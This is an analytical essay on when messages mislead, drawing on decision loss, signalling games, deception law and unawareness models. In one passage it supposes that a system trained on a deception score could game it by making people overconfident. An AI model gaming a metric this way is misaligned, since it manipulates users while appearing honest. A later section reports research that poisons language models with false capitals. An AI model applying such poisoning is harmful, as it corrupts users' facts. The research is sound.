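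In Benz's own approach, developed with van Rooij in *Optimal Assertions, and what they Implicate*, the speaker works backwards. He predicts what the receiver would do after each thing he could say, then chooses an answer that leads her to the best option given what he knows. This amounts to minimising her decision loss against full information. Benz's *Outline of the Foundations for a Theory of Implicatures* assumes that the speaker is fully cooperative and knows what the receiver already believes, which are strong assumptions for a car seller.

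A wrong guess about the receiver's purpose can make an honest answer useless. Suppose a seller has room for only one report on a car, covering either its roadworthiness test or its gearbox. The test report is worth 2 to an ordinary buyer only, and the gearbox report is worth 0.4 to a parts dealer only. If he thinks the person writing to him is an ordinary buyer with probability *r*, the test report is worth 2*r* on average and the gearbox report 0.4 × (1 − *r*), so he should send the test report if *r* is more than 1/6. At *r* = 0.5, sending it gives an average of 1, but dealers learn nothing they can use. If he asked each person what she wants the car for, he could send the right report and raise the average to 1.2.

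Asking the receiver about her decision works only if she can and should answer honestly. She may not have decided what she wants, and a buyer who explains what she cares about also tells a dishonest seller which facts to leave out. The speaker's guess also covers only her current decision. If the seller says "This isn't the car for you", she makes the right choice today but learns nothing she could use when a friend asks about the same model.

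### Accuracy as a summary

A falsehood that does no harm in one decision can do harm in a later one. Suppose the seller of the car with the bad gearbox falsely tells the ordinary buyer that it has crash damage. She declines, as she should, so her decision loss is zero. But if she repeats the claim to the parts dealer, the dealer doesn't order a gearbox and misses a gain of 2. If she inherits the car and has to choose a warranty at a random price, she loses 0.5 on average by insuring against damage that isn't there. A critic who doesn't know what the receiver will do next, or whom she will talk to, can allow for such cases by assessing how accurate her beliefs are. Truthfulness and usefulness then no longer conflict. A 2023 article by Sumers, Ho, Griffiths and Hawkins, cited in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024), treats them as two kinds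 of utility, epistemic and decision-theoretic. By Schervish's result, epistemic utility can itself be an average of decision-theoretic utilities.

This may also help explain why people's ratings of deception in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment followed the listener's beliefs more closely than her payoff from one choice. A rater who sees a buyer left with five false beliefs about a house may be thinking of all the decisions the buyer might base on them. That is a guess, since the researchers didn't ask raters about this.

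Some measures of belief accuracy do not summarize losses over any mix of decisions. Levinstein points out that the absolute difference between a probability and the truth, an obvious measure, is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a house has a 70 per cent chance of having a dry basement, given everything the buyer and seller know. A buyer who believes exactly that has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the seller persuades her that the basement is certainly dry, her expected error falls to 0.3, but her expected loss on the Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.3. The unfounded certainty could not be an improvement for any mix of decisions, because she would expect to choose at least as well if she believed the 70 per cent.

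Abdulhai and colleagues' belief misalignment measure sums absolute differences of this kind. If the listener's beliefs come in degrees, a system trained to reduce that score could do so by making people overconfident about whatever is probably true. Squaring the differences would remove this incentive. The score would then be an average loss over a specific set of decisions, and a critic could dispute that set.

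The weights also determine which beliefs can be left out. In Levinstein's account, a belief gets zero weight only if its holder is certain that no decision will ever depend on it. Even a belief about the grains of sand in the Sahara gets some weight if its holder thinks she might one day be offered a bet on them.

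## False impressions that change no decision

A seller mentions that a nurse owned the car before him, when it was a teacher. The buyer doesn't care who owned it and makes the same choice she would have made if she had known. Her false belief causes no decision loss, so by the decision-loss definition the seller has not misled her.

A much larger error can have just as little effect. Suppose a cautious buyer would lose 80 rather than 20 on a car with crash damage, because she drives other people's children to school. Her other payoffs and her prior are the same as the ordinary buyer's. The seller of the crashed car falsely tells her that one garage has looked after it since it was new. She thinks she is five times as likely to hear this about an undamaged car as about a crashed one, so her probability of crash damage falls from 0.3 to 0.08. Buying still has an expected payoff of about −1,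 so she declines, as she would have done without the lie. Her decision loss is zero, even though the lie cut the probability she gave to the truth by almost three-quarters.

If the ordinary buyer hears the same lie, she buys. She loses 20 if the car has crash damage, but if it is sound she gains 10 that she would otherwise have missed. When the car is sound, her loss against her prior is −10, so by that measure the lie is the opposite of misleading. Her loss against full information is 0, because she would also have bought the car if she had known it was sound. Loss against full information can never be negative, since nobody can do better than the best choice in the true state.

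Some falsehoods are meant to comfort. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, gives the example of a student who asks whether her essay is the worst in the class. Her teacher will probably say no, even if it is. If the course is over and she has nothing left to decide, the false answer makes her feel better without leading her to a worse decision.

Two people can also mislead a buyer together although neither seems to have done so alone. Suppose the seller of the crashed car and his brother each tell the ordinary buyer that it has never been in an accident, and either claim alone would have persuaded her to buy it. She would still have bought the car if one of them had said nothing, so each claim has a loss of 0, though together they cause a loss of 20.

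This case and the lucky purchase are problems with the calculation, and a critic can fix them without changing the definition. She can judge the brothers' claims together. If she has to divide the blame, she can average what each claim adds over the two orders in which the brothers could have spoken, which gives 10 each. She can judge the invented service history as a policy of telling that lie about every car. This policy persuades the ordinary buyer to buy every car, and the buyer's average loss is 2. The cases of the nurse, the cautious buyer and the student are harder.

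### Why require an effect

Almost everything people say leaves somebody with a slightly wrong idea. In *The Law of Deception*, Klass (2018) describes carrying an umbrella back to his office on a dry morning. A colleague who knows that he follows the forecast concludes that it will rain. Klass caused her false belief, but he doesn't think he deceived her. If causing a false belief were enough to count as deception, he argues, the category would be very large and have little to do with behaviour that the law should target. Klass narrows it by requiring that the speaker has violated some duty, while the decision-loss definition requires that the receiver makes a worse choice.

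Harm also explains why people object to being misled, and several laws require it. According to Klass, a person suing for the tort of deceit must prove that she relied on the false statement and was injured as a result. He also cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017) as holding that a false statement by an applicant for citizenship can support a conviction only if it led directly to her naturalisation. Klass uses *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, to show why such laws need to identify a harm.

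The FTC's materiality requirement is looser than the rule for deceit, because a claim need only be likely to affect consumers' choices, even if it didn't affect a particular person. The cautious buyer could not sue for deceit over the invented service history, because she didn't buy the car. An advertiser who made the same claim to the public could still break the FTC's rule, because a service history matters to many buyers. The remark about the nurse would meet neither requirement.

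A receiver's decision loss measures only the harm to the person deceived, but a falsehood can harm others. Klass distinguishes harm to the people deceived from harm to the people a falsehood is about, to honest competitors and to communication in general. If the seller had said that the teacher drove drunk, the buyer might have made the same choice, but the teacher could have lost her reputation. Defamation law covers that case whether or not the listener chose badly.

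### Skyrms's harm condition

The philosopher Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it makes the true state less likely or a false one more likely. As Birch explains, a sender with fewer signals than there are states can't avoid misinformation in this sense, even when being as helpful as possible. Skyrms's further conditions for deception, including a benefit to the sender "at the expense of the receiver", are meant to exclude such cases.

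Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, illustrate this with one of Skyrms's games, which they retell as a story about animals. A female is equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. She signals to a male, who then decides where to mate. The table lists the female's payoff first, then the male's.

| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
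| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send a different one. A male who receives the shared signal gives each of the two types a probability of 1/2. He expects 5 from dry land, 5 from the water and 8 from the beach, so he goes to the beach. If the female is amphibious, her signal has raised the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, which makes it misinformation. If he had known her type, she would have got 2 instead of 10, and he would have got 10 instead of 8. On Skyrms's account, she has deceived him.

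How much the male loses depends on the baseline, which here is full knowledge. Without signals, he would always choose the water and get 6.7 on average, whereas with these signals he averages 8.7. When the female is terrestrial, he gets 8 instead of the 0 he would have got in the water, but her signal also counts as deceptive because he would have got 10 if he had known her type. A signal can therefore meet Skyrms's harm condition even when the receiver would have been worse off without it.

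Fallis and Lewis also reject the verdict, but because they think the male was not misled. If a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and you find the third cup empty, the probability of each remaining cup rises to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, but you have learned something true. Skyrms's definition has stranger results too. Suppose that the ball is under the first cup, and some evidence moves your probabilities from 1/3 each to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. That evidence is misleading by his definition, and so is any evidence that moves them back.

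Fallis and Lewis proposed that a signal is misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate, and deceptive if the sender also benefits from misleading her. Their account doesn't require a cost to the receiver. But it has the awkward consequence that a predatory firefly that copies its prey's mating signal is no longer deceptive once the prey have learned to allow for it. They accepted this, while admitting that the signal seems deceptive. In the later *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they proposed a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the prey.

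A test of accuracy can also miss a harm that a decision test would catch. A commenter on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* imagines someone looking for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of the witnesses want to help her and one-third want to hinder her. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". She now gives the south a probability of 2/3 and the north 1/3. Her probability for the true location has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, but she walks south, directly away from the object.

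Whether her beliefs became less accurate depends on the measure. The logarithmic score improves because it depends only on the probability she assigns to the truth, which rose. The Brier score, summed over the four directions, worsens from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis take no side on which measure is correct, but Schervish's result implies that choosing a measure means choosing which decisions matter.

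They also criticise how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. In another of their games, an amphibious female misleads a male and gets 4 instead of the 0 she would get if he knew her type. But an uninformative signal would have earned her 12. The misleading signal could therefore be a mistake, although Skyrms's analysis counts it as a successful deception. The sender's benefit, like the receiver's loss, depends on the baseline used for comparison.

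Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that theories like Skyrms's count perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly managing a communication channel with limited capacity, while disagreeing about what counts as a bad error. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a 2021 forum post, works through the game above in these terms. Of the stable arrangements, the shared signal is best for the female and separate signals for each type are best for the male. The compromises in between are unstable. On this view it seems unfair to call one signal from the shared code a lie.

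The post accepts the analysis but not the conclusion. Its example is a health agency that advises the public against buying face masks, to save them for doctors. By the standard of joint management, the agency has simply steered people towards the right actions. The post still distinguishes information arranged to reflect what matters for a decision from information arranged to control someone else's decision. A measure of each citizen's decision loss would also flag the agency's advice, even if the population were better off overall.

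### Lies that help the receiver

Birch objects that the harm condition makes white lies impossible by definition. Skyrms himself says in a footnote that "not much hangs" on the condition, and suggests calling deception strong if it harms the receiver and weak if it need not. Birch thinks the condition matters more than that, because biologists who define deception as harmful will not look for deception that benefits the receiver.

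His example is the southern pied babbler, a bird of the Kalahari. Adults make a purring call when they bring food, and nestlings learn by 14 days old to associate it with being fed. Just after the young birds leave the nest, adults also purr when they have no food, including in the minutes after an alarm call. The fledglings approach, which takes them away from the predator.

On Birch's definition, the call deceives the fledglings because they approach only because approaching benefits them when an adult has food, and the call makes food seem more likely. Their past experience of approaching adults when a predator was near does not help explain their response. The definition also requires that the sender's strategy survived natural selection partly because of the payoffs from the receiver's response, but these can be payoffs to the receiver. The call is deceptive even though the fledglings'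 decision loss against silence is negative.

Birch found only one example that persuaded him. He suggests that such cases are rare because the sender has to know more than the receiver about both the state of the world and how best to serve the receiver's interests. Decision theory supports this. If a receiver would choose well once she knew the truth, and only her choice affects her payoff, a falsehood can't do more for her than the truth. A falsehood does better only when she couldn't or wouldn't act on the truth, as with a fledgling that hasn't yet learned what an alarm call means.

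Birch still requires that a deceptive message affect what the receiver does, but not that it leave her worse off. He uses "deceive" for a successful attempt, so a signal is not deceptive if the receiver doesn't respond to it. The lie about the service history doesn't count as deceptive on his definition either, because the cautious buyer declined both before and after it.

### What a harmless false belief costs

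Traditional philosophical definitions include neither requirement. As Fallis and Lewis report, they define deceiving someone as deliberately giving her a false belief. This covers the cautious buyer, the student and, if the seller knew the truth, the remark about the nurse. Most people would probably also call these cases deception, and the human ratings discussed earlier support this. The cases refute decision loss as an account of the ordinary word "deceive", but a regulator can still use it to measure how much damage a message did.

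A better objection is that a false belief is itself a harm, not only a possible cause of one. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, start from the theory that a person's welfare consists in having her desires fulfilled. They claim that most people, most of the time and about most things, want not to have false beliefs, and want this for its own sake. If they are right, the buyer who wants the truth about the previous owner is worse off for being wrong, even if she never finds out.

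Fehige and Wessels offer no survey evidence for the claim, and they say that most of these desires are implicit, so people can have them without ever thinking about them. They anticipate the objection that their argument proves too little, since someone might lack the desire. They reply that respect for the truth should depend on what people want, because otherwise it becomes a kind of idolatry.

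Fehige and Wessels apply this to an advertisement for a painkiller, Anacin-3. It said, truthfully, that hospitals recommend the drug's active ingredient more than any other pain reliever, and readers tended to conclude that hospitals mostly prescribed that brand. Fehige and Wessels then imagine readers who aren't curious about the matter and whose mistake will never affect a decision. They call this permissible deception. The decision-loss definition also implies that nobody was harmed, so the only disagreement is whether to call the case deception.

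Decision theory can accommodate the desire for truth, because a payoff can include anything a person cares about. The objection shows that the critic counted too few payoffs. The critic can make a similar mistake by accepting the buyer's own account of what the buyer wants. Fehige and Wessels point out that people can be wrong about their desires, and that large sectors of the economy work to make them wrong. If a salesman convinces a commuter that she longs for a sports car, he has caused no loss by her own reckoning, so the critic has to use the commuter's actual payoffs.

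A loss in real payoffs isn't enough to make a message misleading. Klass mentions that people prefer Pepsi in blind tastings and Coke when they can see the labels. He takes this as evidence that advertising can change what people want without giving them any false belief. If we treat the blind tasting as the true measure of enjoyment, Coca-Cola's advertising causes a decision loss, but most people would call it manipulative, if anything, rather than misleading. A definition based on decision loss therefore also needs a condition about false or missing beliefs.

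The objection from autonomy doesn't depend on payoffs. Klass quotes the legal scholar David Strauss, who argues that lies told to influence behaviour "interfere with a person's control over her own reasoning process". The buyer who gained 10 from the sound car chose it for a reason that the seller invented. Including her later decisions in the calculation wouldn't answer the objection, because she might do well in all of them and still have followed somebody else's plan. So decision loss can't be a complete account of what is wrong with misleading people.

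The conflict is narrower than it looks, however. If a receiver could have used the truth, hearing it would have led her to a choice at least as good as the one the lie produced, so the speaker can't defend the lie by its good result. If she couldn't have used the truth, as with the fledglings, the lie takes less control away from her. Comforting lies are the exception, because the truth hurts whatever the receiver does about it.

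The harmless-lie defence is also easy to abuse because the speaker usually decides whether it applies. A seller can tell himself, often without knowing, that a buyer who hasn't asked about crashes doesn't care about them or will buy the car anyway.

Many lies that seem harmless do hurt the receiver once the critic includes later decisions. The keen buyer would have bought the crashed car whatever the seller said, so his message about the roadworthiness test cost her nothing at that point. Suppose she can then pay 3 for insurance that pays out 12 if crash damage comes to light. On her prior, she would expect the policy to pay 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 and would buy it. After the message, she expects 0.125 × 12 = 1.5 and doesn't. She therefore loses 20 on the car, instead of 20 + 3 − 12 = 11 with insurance, so the message cost her 9.

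Other people's decisions matter in the same way. The invented service history causes the cautious buyer no loss but costs the ordinary buyer 20 on the crashed car. If the seller put it in an advertisement, it would reach both. A critic who doesn't know who is listening can average over the possible listeners' decisions, as the previous section explained. Here too, the objection shows only that the critic had defined the decision too narrowly.

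That answer fails when there is only one receiver and she has nothing left to decide. Fehige and Wessels discuss a dying woman, Mary, who makes you promise to publish her novel after her death. Suppose you don't mean it. If she would otherwise have asked a friend, she has lost a choice that mattered to her. If there was nobody else to ask, your promise hasn't made any of her decisions worse and never will, but few people would deny that you misled her.

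### Counting accuracy as a payoff

One repair is to add the accuracy of the receiver's beliefs to her payoff. Let *E(m, s)* be the error in her beliefs after message *m* in state *s*, *E_b(s)* her error under the baseline, and λ the payoff she would give up to reduce the error by one unit. The loss becomes

$$L = \big[V_b(s) - u(a(m),s)\big] + \lambda\,\big[E(m,s) - E_b(s)\big]$$

This covers the cases above. The cautious buyer's Brier score for crash damage rises from 0.49 to 0.85, so the invented service history adds 0.36λ to her loss. Mary's false belief also adds to her loss, even though she has no decisions left to make.

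The answer now depends on λ, so a critic who is free to choose λ can reach either verdict. Suppose the ordinary buyer is about to buy a car with a bad gearbox after hearing that it passed its test, and the purchase would lose her 5. A friend who knows about the gearbox tells her, falsely, that the car has been in a crash. She believes him and declines. Her decision improves by 5, but her squared error, summed over the three possible conditions of the car, rises from 0.97 to 2. Her loss therefore changes by −5 + 1.03λ, which means the friend has misled her if λ is more than about 4.9 and helped her if it is less.

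We can settle this case without a precise λ if the baseline is the friend telling her about the gearbox. She would then have declined and held no false belief, so the lie leaves her worse off by 2λ, which is a loss for any positive λ.

The definition becomes empty if the critic sets λ by her own view of the speaker, so she has to get it from the receiver. She could ask how much the buyer would pay to learn a fact that can't affect any decision. A buyer who would pay nothing to find out who owned the car before has lost nothing by hearing the wrong answer, and one who would pay 1 has lost up to 1. The value would differ from fact to fact, so no single λ would be right for all of a person's beliefs. And if most desires for truth are implicit, as Fehige and Wessels say, people may not be able to give a reliable figure.

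Abdulhai and colleagues combined task regret with belief regret, but the weights they fitted don't solve the problem. Those weights reflect other people's ratings of deception, which need not match what the truth was worth to the listener.

Even with a good estimate of λ, the repair gives up some of the reasons for using decision loss. The critic again has to measure how far one mistaken belief is from another, which the original definition let her avoid. When the baseline is full information, every honest message that leaves some doubt now causes a loss, so the umbrella-carrier could again count as misleading. If beliefs can affect payoffs directly, so can comfort. The teacher may claim that relief was worth more to the student than the truth about her essay, and the formula gives no reason to count the value of the truth but not the value of the relief.

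### False facts in language models

Whether a false belief affects a decision is partly an empirical question, and in artificial systems researchers can measure both the belief and the decision. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight language models on documents that named the wrong capital for certain countries, such as Berlin for France, and trained otherwise identical models on the true capitals. The highest dose was 1,000 statements per country.

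The researchers then tested each model directly and in a game. In the direct test, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the true and the false capital as completions of a sentence. In the game, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital was in a particular group of four cities. A player then had to pick the capital from eight cards, using a fixed rule to choose the card that best fitted the answers. The researchers didn't tell the model that its answers would lead to a choice.

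The table gives the results for five of the models in per cent.

| Model | Direct test: false capital preferred | Game: false capital chosen, true → false training | Game: correct choices, true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
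| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

Across the eight models, the false capital won 95.8 to 100 per cent of the direct comparisons, but false training raised the share of games in which the player picked it by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The direct comparisons don't show how often a model would write the false capital if asked, because they included only two named answers.

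The game's design partly explains the small effect on choices. The player's rule can correct any single wrong answer, and the false capital can beat the true one only if it wins at least three of the four questions that separate them, or two of them and a tie-break. A model's answers can therefore shift a lot without changing the pick, as the cautious buyer's beliefs can. But the gap appears before the player applies the rule. On a single separating question, the smallest model favoured the false side 42 per cent of the time after false training, compared with 27 to 29 per cent after true training.

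The other false beliefs also did harm. Correct choices fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, usually by more than choices of the false capital rose, because a mixture of true and false answers can lead the player to a third city. At half the dose, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those apparently undamaged facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed the smallest model's pick from the correct city to the false capital, and for 12 of 18 such games with the next smallest. So a direct question can also miss damage to decisions.

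Correcting the models had a similar result. In one experiment the researchers replaced the true statements with false ones and later trained the models on the truth. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4 per cent of comparisons, but the player picked the right card in only 10.8 per cent of games, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. With models that had never seen the false statements, the player picked the right card in 88.4 per cent of games after the same extra training. Few of the lost games were lost because the player chose the false capital. The models' answers had mostly become uninformative. The finding comes from three runs of one type of model.

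A further experiment used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales, but police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately. As training went on, models that had seen the posts gave the figure 183 less often, with the count falling from 22 of 48 replies to 3. The researchers also checked whether each number was above 50 or above 100, as a simple stand-in for a decision. Wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because the replacement numbers were usually still too high. Models that had seen neutral text got 68 wrong, so the posts can't explain all the errors.

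These experiments tested software and used simple rules in place of a person with goals, so they can't settle whether a harmless false belief counts as misleading. They do show that one decision can be a poor guide to the rest. A critic who excused a false statement because a single choice came out right could have excused most of the false capitals in the game. Relying on direct questions would have led a critic to approve the corrected models, even though their answers were by then almost useless to the player.

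## Leaving a receiver unaware of options or dangers

A receiver can suffer a large loss without holding any false belief. So far, the calculations have mostly covered a receiver who has every option and every state in mind and is unsure only which state holds. But real buyers overlook things. Someone who has never heard that a mechanic will examine a car before she buys it won't think of having it examined, even though she isn't mistaken about mechanics.

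### An inspection nobody mentioned

Suppose a mechanic charges 1 to examine a car and always finds out its true condition. The ordinary buyer has heard, truthfully, that the car passed its test. If she knows about the mechanic, she pays for an inspection and buys only if the car is sound, so she expects 0.625 × 10 − 1 = 5.25. If she doesn't know, she buys outright and expects 2.5. Her unawareness therefore costs her 2.75 on average.

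| State of the car | Probability after a pass | Buys outright | Inspects first | Loss from not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.625 | +10 | +9 | −1 |
| Needs a gearbox | 0.25 | −5 | −1 | 4 |
| Hidden crash damage | 0.125 | −20 | −1 | 19 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 5.25 | 2.75 |

The buyer who doesn't know about the mechanic assigns the same probabilities to the car's condition as a buyer who does, so a critic who checks her beliefs about the car will find nothing wrong. If the car is sound, she does better by 1 because she saves the fee.

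Whether a critic notices the loss depends on the baseline. Suppose the seller knows nothing about the car except the test result. If the critic gives the buyer the seller's knowledge of the car but only two options, she still buys and her loss is 0. The critic gets a loss of 2.75 only by adding the inspection to her options. Full knowledge of the car's condition is also a poor baseline here. The loss is then 0, 5 or 20 whether or not mechanics exist, so it doesn't reflect that one sentence about inspections would have cut her expected loss from 3.75 to 1.

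Measuring a buyer's loss against a fixed list of options can miss a loss even when she knows everything about the car. Suppose the manufacturer replaces faulty gearboxes for free, which would make a car with a bad gearbox worth 10 to her. The seller truthfully tells her the gearbox is bad but doesn't mention the free replacement, and she declines to buy. Declining was her best choice if the only alternative on the list is buying without the replacement, but she lost 10 if the list also includes buying with it.

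### A danger she has never thought of

Another buyer knows that gearboxes fail but has never thought of crash damage. She gives the two states she knows about their usual odds of 5 to 2, so she expects 0.71 × 10 − 0.29 × 5 = 5.71 from buying. She therefore buys every car and loses 2 on average, because three in ten have been in a crash. Hearing that a car passed its test doesn't affect her, because cars pass in both states she considers.

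Now somebody asks her whether she has considered crash damage. The question contains no evidence about this car, but if she then gives crash damage its true probability of 0.3, buying is worth −2 to her and she declines.

That reaction distinguishes her from someone who merely thinks a crash unlikely. She hadn't thought of crash damage, so she had given it no probability, not even zero. A buyer who already gives it a probability of 0.01 still gives it 0.01 after the question. A buyer who gives it zero has thought about it and ruled it out, and Bayes' rule will never raise that probability, whatever evidence she sees.

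She also differs from someone who has heard of a thing but doesn't understand it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. If somebody had asked the doctor what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. She was unaware because she didn't foresee that such a disease could exist.

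### Why standard models of knowledge fail

Economists usually model knowledge with a single set of states, written Ω. An event *E* is a subset of those states, such as all the states in which the car has crash damage. *K(E)* is the set of states in which the person knows that *E* has happened, and *U(E)* is the set in which she is unaware of *E*. The symbol ¬ means "not". Dekel and colleagues make three assumptions about unawareness.

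- If she is unaware of an event, she doesn't know that it has happened, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- She never knows that she is unaware of a specific event. She may know that she is overlooking something, but she can't know that it is crash damage.
- If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Together these give

$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K\big(\neg K(U(E))\big) = \neg K(\Omega)$$

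The first step uses the third assumption, and the next applies the first assumption to the event that she is unaware of *E*. By the second assumption, "she doesn't know that she is unaware of *E*" is true in every state, so it is the whole set Ω. A person who is unaware of anything therefore fails to know something that is true in every state. But standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state, so in these models she can never be unaware of anything.

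A modeller could drop that assumption and keep another standard one, that a person who knows an event also knows whatever it implies. Every event implies Ω, so a buyer who doesn't know Ω knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues then drop both assumptions and require only that someone aware of a thing knows trivial truths about it, such as that a crashed car is a crashed car. In this model, anyone unaware of one thing is still unaware of everything and knows nothing.

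They trace the problem to using states for two purposes. Each state is the modeller's full description of a way the world might be, but it also has to describe what the person thinks possible. If crash damage has never occurred to her, a claim about it should be neither true nor false in the states she imagines, but a standard state makes it one or the other.

Some researchers dispute the conclusion. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) separates three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can handle two of them. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) objects that someone who is unaware already violates the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, so nobody can use that assumption to refute the standard model. He proposes a weaker version of the assumption that allows for unawareness. The car calculations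 don't depend on who is right, because they need only a critic whose list of states is longer than the buyer's.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2004) keeps the two lists separate. The model has several sets of states, ordered by how much they can describe. In the car example, the richest set records whether the gearbox works and whether the car has been in a crash. A poorer set records only the gearbox. Each state in the richest set corresponds to a state in the poorer set that leaves out whether the car has been in a crash. The buyer who has never thought of crashes considers only states in the poorer set, where "it has been in a crash" is neither true nor false. She doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. All three of the assumptions above hold in this model, and she can still know plenty about gearboxes.

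In the model, people can also reason about what others haven't thought of, as a seller must when he decides what to mention.

### Extending her beliefs

Once the buyer has heard of crash damage, she needs a probability for it. Bayes' rule doesn't provide one, since it only removes or reweights possibilities that she already had. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that she keep the relative likelihoods of her old states and move probability proportionally from all of them to the new one. If the new state gets probability δ, each old state *s* goes from *p(s)* to

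$$\hat p(s) = (1-\delta)\,p(s)$$

With δ at 0.3, her probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29 become 0.5 and 0.2, the same as the ordinary buyer's. The name comes from running the process backwards. If she later ruled out crash damage, updating by Bayes' rule would return her probabilities to 0.71 and 0.29.

Karni and Vierø apply the rule to new consequences, new options and new links between the two. Syphilis was a new consequence, which Europeans had not imagined before Columbus even though they knew that sex could transmit disease. Their example of a new link is from Panama, where French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever, a danger that had not occurred to the doctors.

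The rule doesn't determine δ. The buyer declines only if she assigns crash damage a probability above 2/9, or about 0.22. If somebody mentions the danger and she guesses 0.1, she still buys, now expecting a gain of 3.14, and continues to lose 2 on average. Naming a danger without saying how common it is may not protect her.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that when several options carry the new risk, knowing the probability of each new outcome is enough if the risks are independent. If the risks have a common cause, as with two cars from a dealer who buys wrecks at auction, the receiver must also know how they are related. They cite experimental evidence from 2021 that is consistent with reverse Bayesianism, and a criticism that the theory makes no unique prediction about observable choices when the discovery is a new consequence.

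Keeping the old ratio is right only if her old beliefs described cars without crash damage. Suppose instead that she had learned that one car in five has a bad gearbox from records that included crashed cars. She would have started with probabilities of 0.8 for a sound car and 0.2 for a bad gearbox, and expected 7 from buying. Scaling both down to make room for crash damage would give 0.56 and 0.14, but the true figures are 0.5 and 0.2. The probability of crash damage should come entirely from the 0.8, because she had counted the crashed cars as sound.

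### What awareness is worth

By Good's theorem, a receiver never expects to lose by using free information. But a receiver who is unaware of some possibilities can expect to gain and still lose on average, even if her odds for the possibilities she has thought of are correct. For example, a taxi driver gains 2 from buying a sound car, loses 10 if it needs a gearbox, because she misses work, and loses 20 if it has crash damage. She has never thought of crash damage, so she expects 0.71 × 2 − 0.29 × 10 ≈ −1.43 from buying and declines.

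A garage then offers her a free and accurate report on the gearbox. If the gearbox works, she concludes that the car is sound and buys it. She gains 2 on the half of all cars that are sound and loses 20 on the three in ten with crash damage, so her average payoff is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 20 = −5 per car. If she had refused the report, she would have lost nothing. If the garage had also mentioned crash damage, she would have declined the car whatever the gearbox was like.

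Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, proves that information can have negative value for a single decision maker who is unaware of some possibilities. The decision maker has correct prior beliefs about everything he is aware of and fully understands his actions and their payoffs, but his unawareness leads him to misprocess what he learns. Galanis (2016), in *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness*, studies people who insure each other. What they are aware of depends on the state of the world, so the fact that someone has thought of a danger is evidence about that state, and they misread this evidence. Public information then leaves some of them strictly better off and others strictly worse off, and under a condition Galanis identifies, it is bad for everyone.

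*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) defines the value of awareness as the gain in expected return when a person takes every possible state into account, and links it to the value of information. Its two-state example can be illustrated with a street stall. Wet and dry days are equally common, and a full load of the right stock earns 2. The stallholder has never thought of rain, so she carries only sunhats and earns 1 on average.

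Suppose she has room for only one load. Once she thinks of rain, she can carry half hats and half umbrellas, but she still earns 1, so the thought is worth nothing. A forecast would let her carry the right load every day and earn 2, so it is worth 1. If she instead has room for two full loads at no extra cost, the thought of rain is worth 1, because she takes both and earns 2 every day. The forecast then adds nothing.

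The two values add up to 1 in both cases. Quiggin proves that the total is the same for all sets of options with the same best payoff in each state, if the person starts out aware of only one state. Pointing out a danger is therefore most useful when she can easily guard against it, while telling her which danger is real is most useful when she can't guard against them all.

The result depends on what "unaware" means. If the stallholder never distinguished wet days from dry ones, she might consider only stock that sells equally well on both. She would then already carry half of each, and hearing about rain would gain her nothing.

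### Choosing what to bring to mind

A speaker who understands this can profit by choosing which possibilities a receiver thinks about. The seller of a car that passed its test is certain to sell it to a buyer who doesn't know that a mechanic could check it. If the seller mentions mechanics, he sells the car only if it turns out to be sound, which happens five times in eight.

Denying a danger also makes the receiver aware of it, because in Heifetz and colleagues' model a person is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation. A buyer who hadn't thought about crashes starts to think about them when the seller says, "This car has never been in a crash." If she believes him, she expects 5.71, as she did before he spoke, so he gains nothing by saying it.

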